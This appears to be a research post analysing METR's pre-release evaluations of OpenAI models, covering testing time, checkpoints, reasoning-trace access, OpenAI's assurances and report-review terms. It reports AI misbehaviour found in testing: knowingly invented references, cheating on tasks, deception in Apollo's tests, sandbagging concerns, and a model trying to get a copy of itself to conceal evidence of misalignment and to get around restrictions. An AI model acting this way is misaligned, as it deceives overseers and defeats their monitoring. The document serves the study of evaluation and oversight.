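| GPT-4.5 | An earlier checkpoint | 7 days of access; METR says access began a week before release |
| o3 and o4-mini | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days |
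| GPT-5 | The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking; the card names no checkpoint | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | An early checkpoint from 4 November 2025, the final one from 7 November | 2 weeks, according to METR, with a draft report after 10 days |

For GPT-4.5, OpenAI gives the length of METR's access, while METR gives the date it began. If both are right, METR had access until about the day of the release. OpenAI published METR's results in the system card that day, so METR probably had less than a full week to produce them.

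### What can an evaluator do in two weeks?

Of the five reports, OpenAI published the most detailed dates for the one on o1-preview. It gave METR the early version on a Monday, o1-mini that Wednesday, and o1-preview itself on the Tuesday of the following week. METR tested until the Monday after that, three days before the release. Excluding weekends and Labor Day, METR had ten working days in total, five of them with o1-preview.

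Running the tests need not take most of this time. Five attempts at each of the 76 tasks in METR's 2024 suite would take 3,800 hours if every attempt used its full ten hours, but an evaluator running 50 attempts at once would finish in just over three days. This depends on a fast connection to the model, and METR had problems with the speed of its access to o1-preview.

Working out why the agent failed takes longer. Someone has to read the attempts, decide whether the model or the scaffold caused the failure, change the scaffold and run the tasks again. If each round takes five days, a one-week test allows one round and a three-week test allows four. A short test, such as METR's test of GPT-4.5, can therefore produce a score but leaves little time to find out whether that score is too low.

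OpenAI gave some other outsiders access for longer. Red teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful or unwanted output, used various versions of o1-preview and o1-mini for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2024, starting around three weeks before METR got access. OpenAI says red teaming of o1 ran from October to early December.

So OpenAI had versions it was willing to share with outsiders well before it gave one to METR. But a version shared earlier is likely to differ more from the released model. OpenAI partly avoided this problem with o1-preview by giving METR an early version and, eight days later, a newer one. METR could start on its scaffold with the first version and check the results on the second.

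### Why does an earlier checkpoint matter?

A model can improve noticeably in the last stage before release. OpenAI ran its own hacking tests on a nearly finished version of o1-preview and later repeated them on the final version. With 12 attempts at each challenge, the nearly finished version solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and the final version solved 43.0%. At professional level, the figure rose from 2.5% to 7.3%. Neither version solved any university-level challenges.

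Both versions had already been through safety training. The final version did about as well as one without that training, so the nearly finished version probably had the ability but didn't show it. An evaluator who had tested only the nearly finished version would have underestimated o1-preview's hacking ability.

The improvement didn't change OpenAI's rating of o1-preview as low risk for cybersecurity. The biggest gain was on the high-school challenges, which OpenAI doesn't use to assess risk. But a similar gain in a model close to a dangerous threshold could change that model's rating.

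Small changes matter more for agents than for a model that only answers questions, because an agent has to get many steps right. Suppose a task takes 40 commands, and a single badly formatted command ruins the attempt. An agent that formats 98% of its commands correctly will get through all 40 commands 45% of the time. At 99.5%, it will get through 82% of the time. Real agents can often recover from a bad command, so the actual difference would be smaller. Still, a developer could consider a change from 98% to 99.5% minor even though an evaluator would find the agent much more capable.

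Even a test of the final version can soon go out of date. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 and replaced it with an improved version on 17 December. Settings can also differ between a test and the public product. OpenAI ran its own dangerous-capability tests of GPT-5 with the verbosity setting, which controls how much the model writes, higher than customers could choose at launch. It warned that this can change the scores.

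### Which o1 did the system card describe?

The system card OpenAI published with o1 gave results for an earlier checkpoint under the name "o1", and this caused a public argument. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on some of OpenAI's own benchmarks and asked what OpenAI had done to make it worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that OpenAI had run some of those tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions than the release version.

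Another user asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card. Roon answered that OpenAI had to write more of these cards because progress was so rapid, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities.

thezvi thought this was unacceptable. The point of the card was to establish whether o1 was dangerous before its release, and readers had no way of knowing that many of the figures belonged to a weaker model. The card also had no results for o1 pro, a more powerful version that OpenAI released at the same time. The blogger sent OpenAI questions and a draft of the post on 11 December and had received no substantive answer two days later.

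On 19 December, OpenAI added a note to the card that named two checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Tests OpenAI ran or arranged on it |
|---|---|
| The release version of 5 December | Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations, bias, honesty of the reasoning trace, performance in other languages |
| A nearly final checkpoint | Tests under the Preparedness Framework, and outside red teaming |

The note shows that the criticism was too broad, since the blogger had also dismissed the refusal and jailbreak results as belonging to a different model. But it confirms the most important part, that OpenAI decided whether it could release o1 using Preparedness tests it had not run on the version it released.

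OpenAI's defence was that the two checkpoints shared a base model and that further training had made only incremental improvements in following instructions and producing the right format. It therefore judged that the earlier results still applied.

This argument is reasonable for some dangers. A model's knowledge of biology comes mostly from its main training, and learning to follow formats better won't teach it much about pathogens. The argument is weaker for autonomy, because METR had judged about 70% of o1's failures spurious, including many in which the agent misused its tools, and better instruction following could have prevented some of these. The late changes probably didn't solve the problem, though, since o1 still struggled with tools in METR's time horizon study three months after the release.

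It is also unclear exactly which checkpoint METR had. The note says outside red teaming used the nearly final checkpoint, but elsewhere in the card OpenAI says it gave outsiders several versions over about two months. OpenAI describes METR's version only as "an earlier checkpoint", and a METR researcher later confirmed online that it was neither the released o1 nor o1 pro.

US AISI and UK AISI, the government institutes that tested o1 before its release, had the same difficulty. They warned that an updated version of the model might give different results.

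### Was OpenAI rushing its testers?

The length of testing became a public issue in April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3. According to TechBriefly (2025), people who had tested OpenAI's models said they had six months to test GPT-4 and found some of its concerning abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3. One person testing the full version of o3 called the change "reckless".

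The six-month figure is plausible. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023, which left about seven months for testing and adjustment. The figure for o3 looks harder to reconcile with METR's 15 days, but both could be true because testers may have received access on different dates. The tester who complained also had the full version, while METR had earlier checkpoints during its 15 days.

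OpenAI says it gave its outside assessors, as a group, both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini, but its summary of METR's work mentions only the early checkpoints. METR may therefore have received the launch candidates too late to test them properly, or OpenAI may have given them only to other assessors.

The critics also objected to testing checkpoints. The Decoder (2025) reports that a former OpenAI technical employee called it bad practice to test a version that would keep changing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

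OpenAI's own results for o1-preview are evidence against this as a general claim, because OpenAI described the gain in hacking scores from the nearly final version to the final one as nontrivial. The o3 checkpoints may have been closer to the final model, but the system card does not compare METR's results on the two.

Another complaint was that OpenAI tested its newer models less deeply. In its safety report on o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, OpenAI reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve a particular biology task but gave no fine-tuning results for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

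Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said that the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also argued that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

Automation weakens the comparison with GPT-4. Many of GPT-4's testers explored the model by hand, while METR had a suite of tasks ready to run on o3, so two weeks in 2025 could produce far more data than two weeks in 2022. But automated tests find only what someone designed them to find, and METR's longest test lasted only about three weeks. If GPT-4's testers really needed two months to notice some of its abilities, a test that short could miss similar surprises in a newer model.

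### The test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, day by day

METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which shows that an evaluator may get to spend only a small part of the official evaluation period on the final model.

| November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 4 | OpenAI gives METR an early checkpoint |
| Wednesday 5 | METR gains access to the model's reasoning traces and sends OpenAI its checklist of questions |
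| Friday 7 | OpenAI gives METR a second checkpoint |
| Monday 10 | OpenAI answers the most important questions |
| Tuesday 11 | METR learns that the second checkpoint is the final one |
| Wednesday 12 | METR learns that a bug may have affected its results from that checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat the tests |
| Friday 14 | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR worked for a week before it knew which checkpoint was final. A day later it received a warning that its results for that checkpoint might be wrong, and two days after that it sent OpenAI a preliminary report. After the warning, it collected all the results in its published report except those labelled as coming from the early checkpoint. METR says the whole evaluation took two weeks, which, counting from 4 November, left it about six days after the warning to produce its final figures.

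This partly supports OpenAI's point about automation. METR could repeat its main measurement in less than a week because it had a finished suite and a working scaffold. An evaluator who relied on exploring the model by hand could not have done that.

The slower work was harder to repeat. METR had read many failed attempts from an early checkpoint to find out whether the model's failures reflected real limits. METR also tested the model on the two long software projects that GPT-5 had failed, running five attempts at each project, three of them with the early checkpoint. All ten attempts failed, so the choice of checkpoint probably didn't matter much here. It would have mattered more if the results had been close to a dangerous level.

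METR also tried the model in Codex, the scaffold that OpenAI built for its coding models. OpenAI had designed the model for that kind of use, but METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, well below the estimate it got with its own scaffold. However, METR could not run Codex on exactly the same tasks, and it did not complete a fully fair comparison during the assessment.

METR examined 81 attempts with visible reasoning for signs of sandbagging or tampering, compared with 789 for GPT-5. It called the sample very limited and said it hoped to cover all its main tests in future. Lack of time may not have been the only reason for the smaller sample, since the terms of access to the reasoning traces also differed from those for the main tests.

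Because of bugs like this one, even a final checkpoint can give an evaluator misleading results. METR did not record in its log what the bug did or how much it changed the scores. If OpenAI had found it a week later, METR might have published a result for a faulty version of the model.

### Did METR get more time as the models improved?

METR had more time to test GPT-5 than it had for any earlier model whose testing period has a published length, but the periods did not increase steadily from model to model. The difference is even larger when each period is divided by the number of models tested in it.

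| Test | Length | Models | Days per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 14 days | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 days | 1 | 7 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 15 days | 2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 21 days | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 14 days | 1 | 14 |

This measure is rough, because METR could test two models at once and reuse much of its work on one for the other. But it suggests that the increase from one week for GPT-4.5 to 15 days for o3 and o4-mini was smaller than it looks. The clear improvement came with GPT-5, and METR lost part of that improvement three months later.

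The differences make some sense given the models involved. GPT-4.5 was weaker than o1 on most dangerous-capability tests, so a quick check was easier to justify. GPT-5 was a major release, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest improvement on it. o3 fits this explanation less well, because it was stronger than any public model METR had tested, yet METR had about two weeks to test both it and a second model.

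METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 and one week to test GPT-4.5, but the longer period was not necessarily more generous, because METR also had more to do. It ran quick experiments on GPT-4.5 and compared the results with OpenAI's. For GPT-5, it also classified failures, searched hundreds of reasoning traces, and assessed three ways the model might cause a catastrophe.

The tests also became larger. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2 million in its earlier work, partly because OpenAI's interface for the model made the scaffold use more tokens per action. This was the highest limit METR had used. It found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million tokens, so it could probably save some time with a lower limit.

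The versions that METR received improved more consistently. It tested earlier checkpoints of o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, but it had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for at least a week. In June 2026, METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests OpenAI had removed some of its safeguards. OpenAI still offered early checkpoints to outside testers more generally. It lists them, along with models that have fewer safeguards, in an account of its external testing that uses GPT-5 as an example.

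An evaluator benefits from access to both the final checkpoint, which is what the public will get, and a version with fewer safeguards. Testing the latter can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden, as it did in OpenAI's hacking tests of o1-preview.

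## What did OpenAI let METR see?

OpenAI told METR much more about GPT-5 than it had about o1. METR tested o1 without knowing which format the model had learned for using tools. For GPT-5, OpenAI supplied all the key background information METR requested and let it read the model's reasoning in some tests. This helped METR judge whether its scores could be badly wrong, although it had to take many of OpenAI's statements on trust.

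The table shows what METR received for each test. A dash means that OpenAI's system card mentions nothing of that kind.

| Model | OpenAI's own test results | Reasoning traces | Background information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | — | — | METR lacked the tool formats and other facts about training |
| GPT-4.5 | A subset, with help in interpreting it | None exist, because the model answers without a trace | — |
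| o3 and o4-mini | A subset, with help in interpreting it | — | — |
| GPT-5 | Selected results | In some tests | All the key information METR requested, including answers to a checklist |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Some benchmark scores | In 81 attempts | Answers to an extended checklist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Some benchmark scores | Available through the API | Answers to a later questionnaire, a guide to OpenAI's scaffold, and reports of internal incidents |

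### Why did the tool formats matter for o1?

To use a tool, a model writes a request in a particular format, and the scaffold detects the request and carries it out. If the scaffold was built for a different format from the one the model learned in training, the model's requests may fail.

If METR had known o1's formats, it could have changed its scaffold to match them and rerun the failed tasks. This could have exposed spurious failures and made the remaining ones better evidence of o1's real limits. Instead, METR had to find a workable format by trial and error. A short technical document might have saved it days of work.

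### What could METR learn from OpenAI's own results?

OpenAI gave METR some of its internal test results for GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, and explained how to read them. METR could compare these results with its own.

The explanations matter because the same score can mean different things in different tests. For example, one test in the GPT-4.5 card requires models to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI corrected a grading error in this test after running it on o1 and GPT-4o, and estimated that those older models might gain 1 to 5 percentage points under the new grading. Someone who saw only the scores would slightly overestimate how much GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4o.

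METR told OpenAI that evaluations based on verifying a developer's internal results were promising. A developer has more computing power, more time and earlier access than any outsider, so it can run tests that METR can't. An outside group could check the developer's work by reading a sample of the model's attempts, rerunning some of them, and asking what the developer had left out.

METR couldn't do much of this in its week with GPT-4.5. A proper check would also require a full list of the tests OpenAI had run, not just the results it chose to share.

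OpenAI later tried something closer to METR's idea with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if somebody deliberately trained it to be harmful. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it did this training itself and had outside experts review its methods and results over several weeks. The reviewers saw records of the test runs and details of the training. OpenAI changed its process in response, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others.

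OpenAI argued that a review was more useful here than a separate test, because few organisations outside the major AI companies could run such large experiments. This is a good reason for a review, but the reviewers still depended on OpenAI's records, so they could find flaws in the experiments OpenAI showed them much more easily than they could discover experiments it hadn't mentioned.

### What can a reasoning trace add?

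A trace can help an evaluator tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. OpenAI was already using traces this way when it released o1. It used a monitor based on GPT-4o to check more than 100,000 of o1-preview's traces and answers. The monitor flagged 180 responses, or 0.17%, as deceptive. In 43 of these, the model had made something up and its trace contained evidence that this was deliberate.

This happened mostly when a user asked for references and the model had no way to look them up. In one case, the trace suggested that the model knew it couldn't find real papers but listed references anyway. A tester who saw only the answer couldn't tell whether the model had misremembered a false reference or knowingly invented it. Similarly, METR can't tell from a failed task alone whether the model was unable to do it or failed deliberately.

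For o3, METR could say only that it had seen no sign of deliberate underperformance in the model's outputs. OpenAI's later work suggests that the model's reasoning traces would have been a much better source. In a section added to the o3 card in April 2026, OpenAI reported that monitors that could read the traces were substantially more informative than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

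OpenAI also tested whether o3 could follow a user's instructions about how to write its reasoning traces. It rarely could, and its success rate fell towards 1% as the reasoning got longer. A model that can't change its reasoning on request would probably also struggle to keep a complicated plan out of it. This makes o3's traces fairly trustworthy evidence about sandbagging, the main concern METR had left unresolved.

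OpenAI let METR read some of GPT-5's reasoning traces, and METR found no clear evidence of sandbagging. To judge how far to trust that result, METR had to ask OpenAI how the company had trained the model.

### What did OpenAI promise about GPT-5?

METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model. OpenAI published summaries of six of its answers in the GPT-5 card. Each answer supports a step in METR's argument but leaves some question unresolved.

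| OpenAI's assurance | What METR could infer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities | Low scores reflected the model's limits, not abilities that a user could later restore | Other training may have hidden an ability by accident |
| It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces | Clean traces were real evidence that the model wasn't planning to underperform | Indirect pressure |
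| The abilities METR measured fitted the trend in effective training compute | A sudden jump in the ability to sandbag or sabotage research was unlikely | An ability METR didn't measure might have grown faster |
| It had no particular reason to think the traces were harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR could rely on its experience with other models' traces | OpenAI may not have looked for such a reason |
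| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results | OpenAI's much larger set of tests had not shown METR to be wrong | Evidence that nobody had collected |
| It knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance | METR's score was not far below what OpenAI's own staff could achieve | Smaller improvements, and techniques that people discovered later |

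The second assurance covers only direct pressure, which a developer applies by penalising a model for what it writes in its trace. The model may then learn to leave out the incriminating thought while still acting on it. Indirect pressure is harder to avoid. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks it couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken, and rewarded it for admitting this. Such training grades the model's behaviour rather than its reasoning, but the same model produces both. As it learns to give acceptable answers, it might also learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable.

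The third assurance depends on effective training compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If a developer doubles the computation and also finds a method that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute quadruples. A model's abilities tend to grow fairly predictably with effective compute, so METR found an on-trend result reassuring.

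"Drastically" was a reasonable standard for GPT-5, because its time horizon was so short that a technique that increased it by 50% wouldn't have changed METR's conclusions. METR would need a stricter promise for a model with a 15-hour horizon, because the same technique would matter there.

The answers made METR much more confident in its conclusions, but readers can't judge the answers as well as METR could. Sato, who works at METR, said online that METR had removed further details, the specific wording of the checklist and some longer trace extracts from its public report, and that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. But the exact wording of a statement like "no direct training pressure" determines how much OpenAI has promised.

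### What would it take to check the promises?

METR repeated the exercise for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. In its report, METR said it had not independently verified OpenAI's assurances and was assuming they were true.

An unverified assurance is still evidence, because a company takes some risk by making a false statement to an evaluator. But the staff filling in a safety checklist may also be mistaken, because in a large company another team can have a useful tool they have never heard of.

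METR can learn more from a checklist question by making sure it reaches people who are likely to know the answer and report it. Suppose, as an invented example, that METR starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that OpenAI has a technique that would drastically improve the model's score. If the people answering would know about such a technique and report it 80% of the time, then hearing nothing from them lowers the chance to about 2%. If they would report it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%.

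The claim about elicitation is the easiest to partly check, because METR can try OpenAI's tools itself. In November it tried Codex, which performed worse than METR's own scaffold. Such a test can show that a particular tool doesn't help, but to find out whether OpenAI had a better one, METR would need to talk to the people who use the model every day or see their internal documentation.

Checking the claim about training pressure would require much more sensitive information. METR would have to see what OpenAI rewarded at each stage of training and whether the graders, which are often models, could read the traces. It would need records of the whole process, since even a short stage of training might teach a model to hide its reasoning. Checking the claim about effective compute would require figures for several successive models, and companies usually keep those figures secret.

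The hardest thing to check is whether anyone at OpenAI knows of contrary evidence. An evaluator could search records of internal incidents and interview employees, but could never be certain of having found everything.

METR did some of this with Anthropic. When it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked for similar assurances, then followed up in writing and interviewed employees. Anthropic also told METR how much effective compute had grown from one model to the next. Several people are less likely than one to overlook the same problem and would find it harder to keep up the same false story, though interviews don't prove that a statement is true.

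METR now proposes to analyse AI companies' internal incidents and examine whether their training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. This would test the assurance about hidden reasoning that METR had to accept without verifying for GPT-5.

### What changed in November 2025?

OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered two new subjects, one of which was OpenAI's own use of the model. METR reports that OpenAI was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it carry out security-critical functions without some human oversight.

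METR needed to know this because much of its case depended on evidence from OpenAI. If the model had helped to run OpenAI's safety tests, it might have had an easy opportunity to tamper with the results OpenAI was using to reassure METR. The assurance makes this less likely, though "some human oversight" could mean anything from a careful review of every action to an occasional check of the logs.

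The other new subject was METR's forecast that OpenAI's models would stay below a 20-hour time horizon for six months. METR had chosen its 60-day allowance for unreleased models before OpenAI told it anything relevant. OpenAI then shared confidential information, and METR concluded that the 20-hour limit was justified. The report doesn't reveal that information, so this is the hardest part for an outsider to assess.

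OpenAI's assurance about elicitation also changed. In August, OpenAI said it knew of no technique or tool that would drastically improve performance, while in November it said it had shared any such technique with METR. The November version allows that one may exist, and it is more useful to an evaluator, who can then try the technique.

METR's summary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may also contain a mistake. It includes an assurance about how easy it is to monitor "GPT-5's reasoning traces", which METR may have copied from the earlier table. As written, the assurance doesn't clearly cover the new model.

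METR read the traces from only 81 attempts, compared with 789 for GPT-5, and most of the 81 didn't come from its tests of ability:

- 30 were stories in which a model might blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die.
- 20 tested how well the model could plan to get around safety controls.
- 31 were attempts at RE-Bench tasks, 11 of them by an early checkpoint.

Only the last group could show whether the model was holding back on the tasks METR used to estimate its time horizon, and none of the attempts came from HCAST, which supplied 90 of the 170 tasks. METR ran a monitor on the 51 attempts in the last two groups. The monitor flagged seven, all of which METR's staff judged to be false alarms.

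A small sample limits such a search. The table shows the chance that a random sample contains at least one attempt in which the model reasons about sandbagging, depending on how often the model does this.

| How often the model reasons about sandbagging | 31 attempts | 81 attempts | 789 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt in 1,000 | 3% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 attempt in 100 | 27% | 56% | Over 99% |
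| 1 attempt in 20 | 80% | 98% | Over 99% |

The chance of catching it would be even lower, because a monitor misses some cases. The November search could probably have detected a model that sandbagged routinely on RE-Bench, but it could easily have missed one that did so occasionally.

### Why does zero data retention matter?

OpenAI gave METR the traces through a separate connection to the model. METR describes this connection as lacking "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the company running a model doesn't keep the text it produces for a customer. OpenAI can still look at the text as it passes through, and says in the GPT-5 card that it screens these customers' outputs for biological and chemical dangers and can act on what it detects.

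An evaluator wants this protection because its tasks are useful only while models haven't seen them. If OpenAI keeps a copy of a task and the agent's solution, that text could end up in the training data for a later model, which might then do well on the task because it remembers the answer. METR would have to replace the task, and long tasks are expensive to make because skilled people must spend many hours attempting them. OpenAI could also learn from the stored text what METR looks for when it tries to catch a model cheating or sandbagging.

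A contract can let OpenAI keep text but forbid training on it. But METR would have to trust OpenAI to keep the stored copies out of its training data, another promise that METR couldn't easily check. OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep records, since a competitor that obtained raw traces could use them to train its own models.

METR may have read so few traces because it lacked zero data retention, though it doesn't say so. Its choice of tests fits that explanation, because it had already published the RE-Bench tasks and would lose less by letting OpenAI store attempts at them.

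The day METR published its November report, OpenAI listed "zero-data retention where needed" among the things it had provided to outside testers of GPT-5. This is compatible with METR's report, which covers a different model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR's main tests of that model may have had zero-data retention. But an evaluator that must choose between reading the model's reasoning and protecting its test tasks will probably read less of the reasoning.

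### Did other outside testers see more?

Apollo Research had no access to o1's reasoning traces. According to OpenAI, Apollo instead used a simple prompt to have the model write short summaries of its reasoning. These are much weaker evidence than the traces, because a model that deceives, as o1 did in Apollo's tests, can also write a false summary.

Apollo could read GPT-5's traces, but OpenAI limited how quickly Apollo could make requests. Such a limit can matter a lot in a large study, and Apollo's included more than 4,600 attempts. The traces still allowed Apollo to show that the model reasoned deceptively before it acted covertly. With o1, Apollo could only infer this from the model's behaviour and its summaries.

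The UK AI Security Institute had less access in at least one study. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and three Anthropic models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants. The institute had the full traces for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5. It found no sabotage by any of the four.

The missing traces make this result less reassuring for GPT-5. An assistant can sabotage a project by doing slightly worse work than it could, and the trace may be the only sign that this was deliberate. A model may also behave well because it suspects a test. Souly and colleagues looked for such suspicions in both traces and outputs, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering and in 26.5% when it didn't. Someone who can read only GPT-5's outputs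 may therefore underestimate how often it suspects a test.

The institute did this work after GPT-5's release, and it may have had better access in its pre-release tests of OpenAI's models. Still, OpenAI did not give every serious evaluator, even a government one, the access to GPT-5's traces that it gave METR.

### What did METR get for GPT-5.6 Sol?

By June 2026, OpenAI was filling several of the earlier gaps in METR's access. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought through the API, rather than the summaries ChatGPT shows ordinary users. METR did not say whether this API access had zero data retention.

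OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, written for outside testers, which was the kind of practical help METR had lacked with o1. The guide would also have been useful in November, when METR got poor results from Codex and suspected that OpenAI had designed it for a different way of working. In place of the GPT-5 checklist, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from a questionnaire METR had written for a pilot project called the Frontier Risk Report.

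The most revealing addition was information about what the model had done inside OpenAI. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI also reported a higher rate of attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions. METR could hardly have learned this from its own tests, which were brief and used tasks it had set up itself, while OpenAI's staff were using the model for real work.

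The reports partly reassured METR, because the model's bad behaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had both caught it through monitoring and told METR about it. METR thought this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It gave some credit to OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, since such training can teach a model to hide its intentions.

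This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI can catch a clumsy model, but weaker evidence that it can catch a careful one, because OpenAI can share only the incidents it has noticed. METR acknowledged this problem and said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. OpenAI might have made those models safer, or they might have learned to avoid its monitoring. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't determine which happened, because doing so would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

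## Who controlled METR's reports, and did its findings bind OpenAI?

OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system cards about METR's tests. It also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that relied on secret information, though METR says OpenAI's reviews of two later reports did not change METR's conclusions. METR's findings did not bind OpenAI, which made every release decision itself.

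### Two accounts of the same test

The public could learn about METR's tests from OpenAI's system cards or METR's own reports. For the cards, OpenAI either publishes excerpts that it has agreed on with the evaluator, or writes its own summary and shows it to the evaluator before release, according to its answers to a mid-2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI.

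In the o3 card, OpenAI labelled the text about METR as its own summary and linked to METR's full report. The summary was fairly candid, since it included the cheating, the warning about sandbagging, and METR's view that testing a finished model supports only limited assurances about safety.

Still, the summary left out useful details. OpenAI noted that o3's cheating rate varied across tasks, but didn't say how much more common cheating was on RE-Bench than on HCAST. It also didn't mention o3's low average score on RE-Bench, which METR had charted in its report. That omission made o3 look more capable, so OpenAI probably didn't intend it to reassure anyone.

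For the eight weeks between the release of o1 and METR's own report on it, the public had only OpenAI's account and could not compare it with METR's.

The METR section of the GPT-5 card is longer and includes METR's criticism of testing so late. It lacks the label OpenAI used for o3, so readers can't tell who chose the wording.

### What METR agreed to

METR opened its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a note on independence. METR had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep information secret. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its legal and communications teams had to review and approve the report. A footnote gave more detail:

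- METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was to protect confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about safety.
- METR had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review, or made any other change it considered problematic.
- METR could freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on access that had since become public.
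- OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on it to provide.

OpenAI had a legal right to block publication of METR's conclusions, and METR had only informal protection against this. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One requires the tester to get written approval before publishing anything and sets no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, so METR's contract may differ.

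The same excerpt makes a tester's results confidential if they come from a model that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. The rule covers "versions and snapshots" of a model, so results from an early checkpoint could remain confidential after the final version comes out. METR did much of its testing on such checkpoints. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for everything except trade secrets.

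One of the contracts also makes its own terms confidential. A tester who signed it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI could veto the report. Readers can take a veto into account only if they know about it, so METR's disclosure was valuable even though the terms were weak.

The two organisations also described the review differently. OpenAI says it checks reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, while METR mentioned only confidentiality and intellectual property. Checking for accuracy is useful because an evaluator can misunderstand how a model works, but it lets the company challenge judgments, such as whether a failure was spurious. It's unclear why a review for trade secrets needed the communications team.

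### Why did METR accept these terms?

METR thought it was valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with an outsider who would keep them confidential. It also thought it was very reasonable for a developer to check a report for secrets the evaluator had included by accident. And it wanted to try out ways of doing outside evaluations without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship.

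The first two reasons justify letting OpenAI remove a particular secret, but not letting it block a conclusion, and a contract could permit only the removal of secrets. METR's third reason explains why it didn't insist on such a contract. That reason is a good one in a pilot, since a company may refuse to take part if the first version comes with strict obligations.

That reason gets weaker the longer the arrangement lasts. In June 2026, more than three years after the GPT-4 test, METR repeated the note almost word for word in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It again called the work an excellent step forward, but changed November's "pilot" to "evaluation".

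OpenAI has since made an explicit agreement with another evaluator, Apollo Research, that covers much of what METR had only as an informal understanding. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work inside OpenAI (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions (Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

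### Were the terms the same for the earlier tests?

METR had even less freedom in its first test for OpenAI, which was of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside OpenAI.

The terms for the tests of o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4.5 are less clear. OpenAI described its general practice in its survey answers, a few months after releasing o3. Evaluators who tested a model independently after its release could publish freely, but they needed approval to publish results from before release. METR had already tested o3 when OpenAI gave these answers, so the approval requirement probably applied to its o3 report.

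The evidence is more direct for GPT-5. OpenAI lists METR's report among the outside work that it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy before publication. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, a summary of that report, also mentions a non-disclosure agreement and legal review. So OpenAI was reviewing METR's reports before METR described the terms in detail that November.

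METR later had more control over a different kind of report, its early 2026 assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies had no right to approve the public report, though each could decide which of its secrets METR could include. METR called this a "meaningful improvement" over earlier arrangements. But its report on the next OpenAI model it evaluated, GPT-5.6 Sol, again needed OpenAI's approval.

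### Does more information mean less freedom?

Under these terms, the more METR relied on secret information, the more control OpenAI had over what METR could publish. The table applies METR's description of the terms to the main parts of an evaluation.

| Part of the evaluation | What METR needs | Can METR publish it without approval after the model's release? |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the released version | The public model | Yes |
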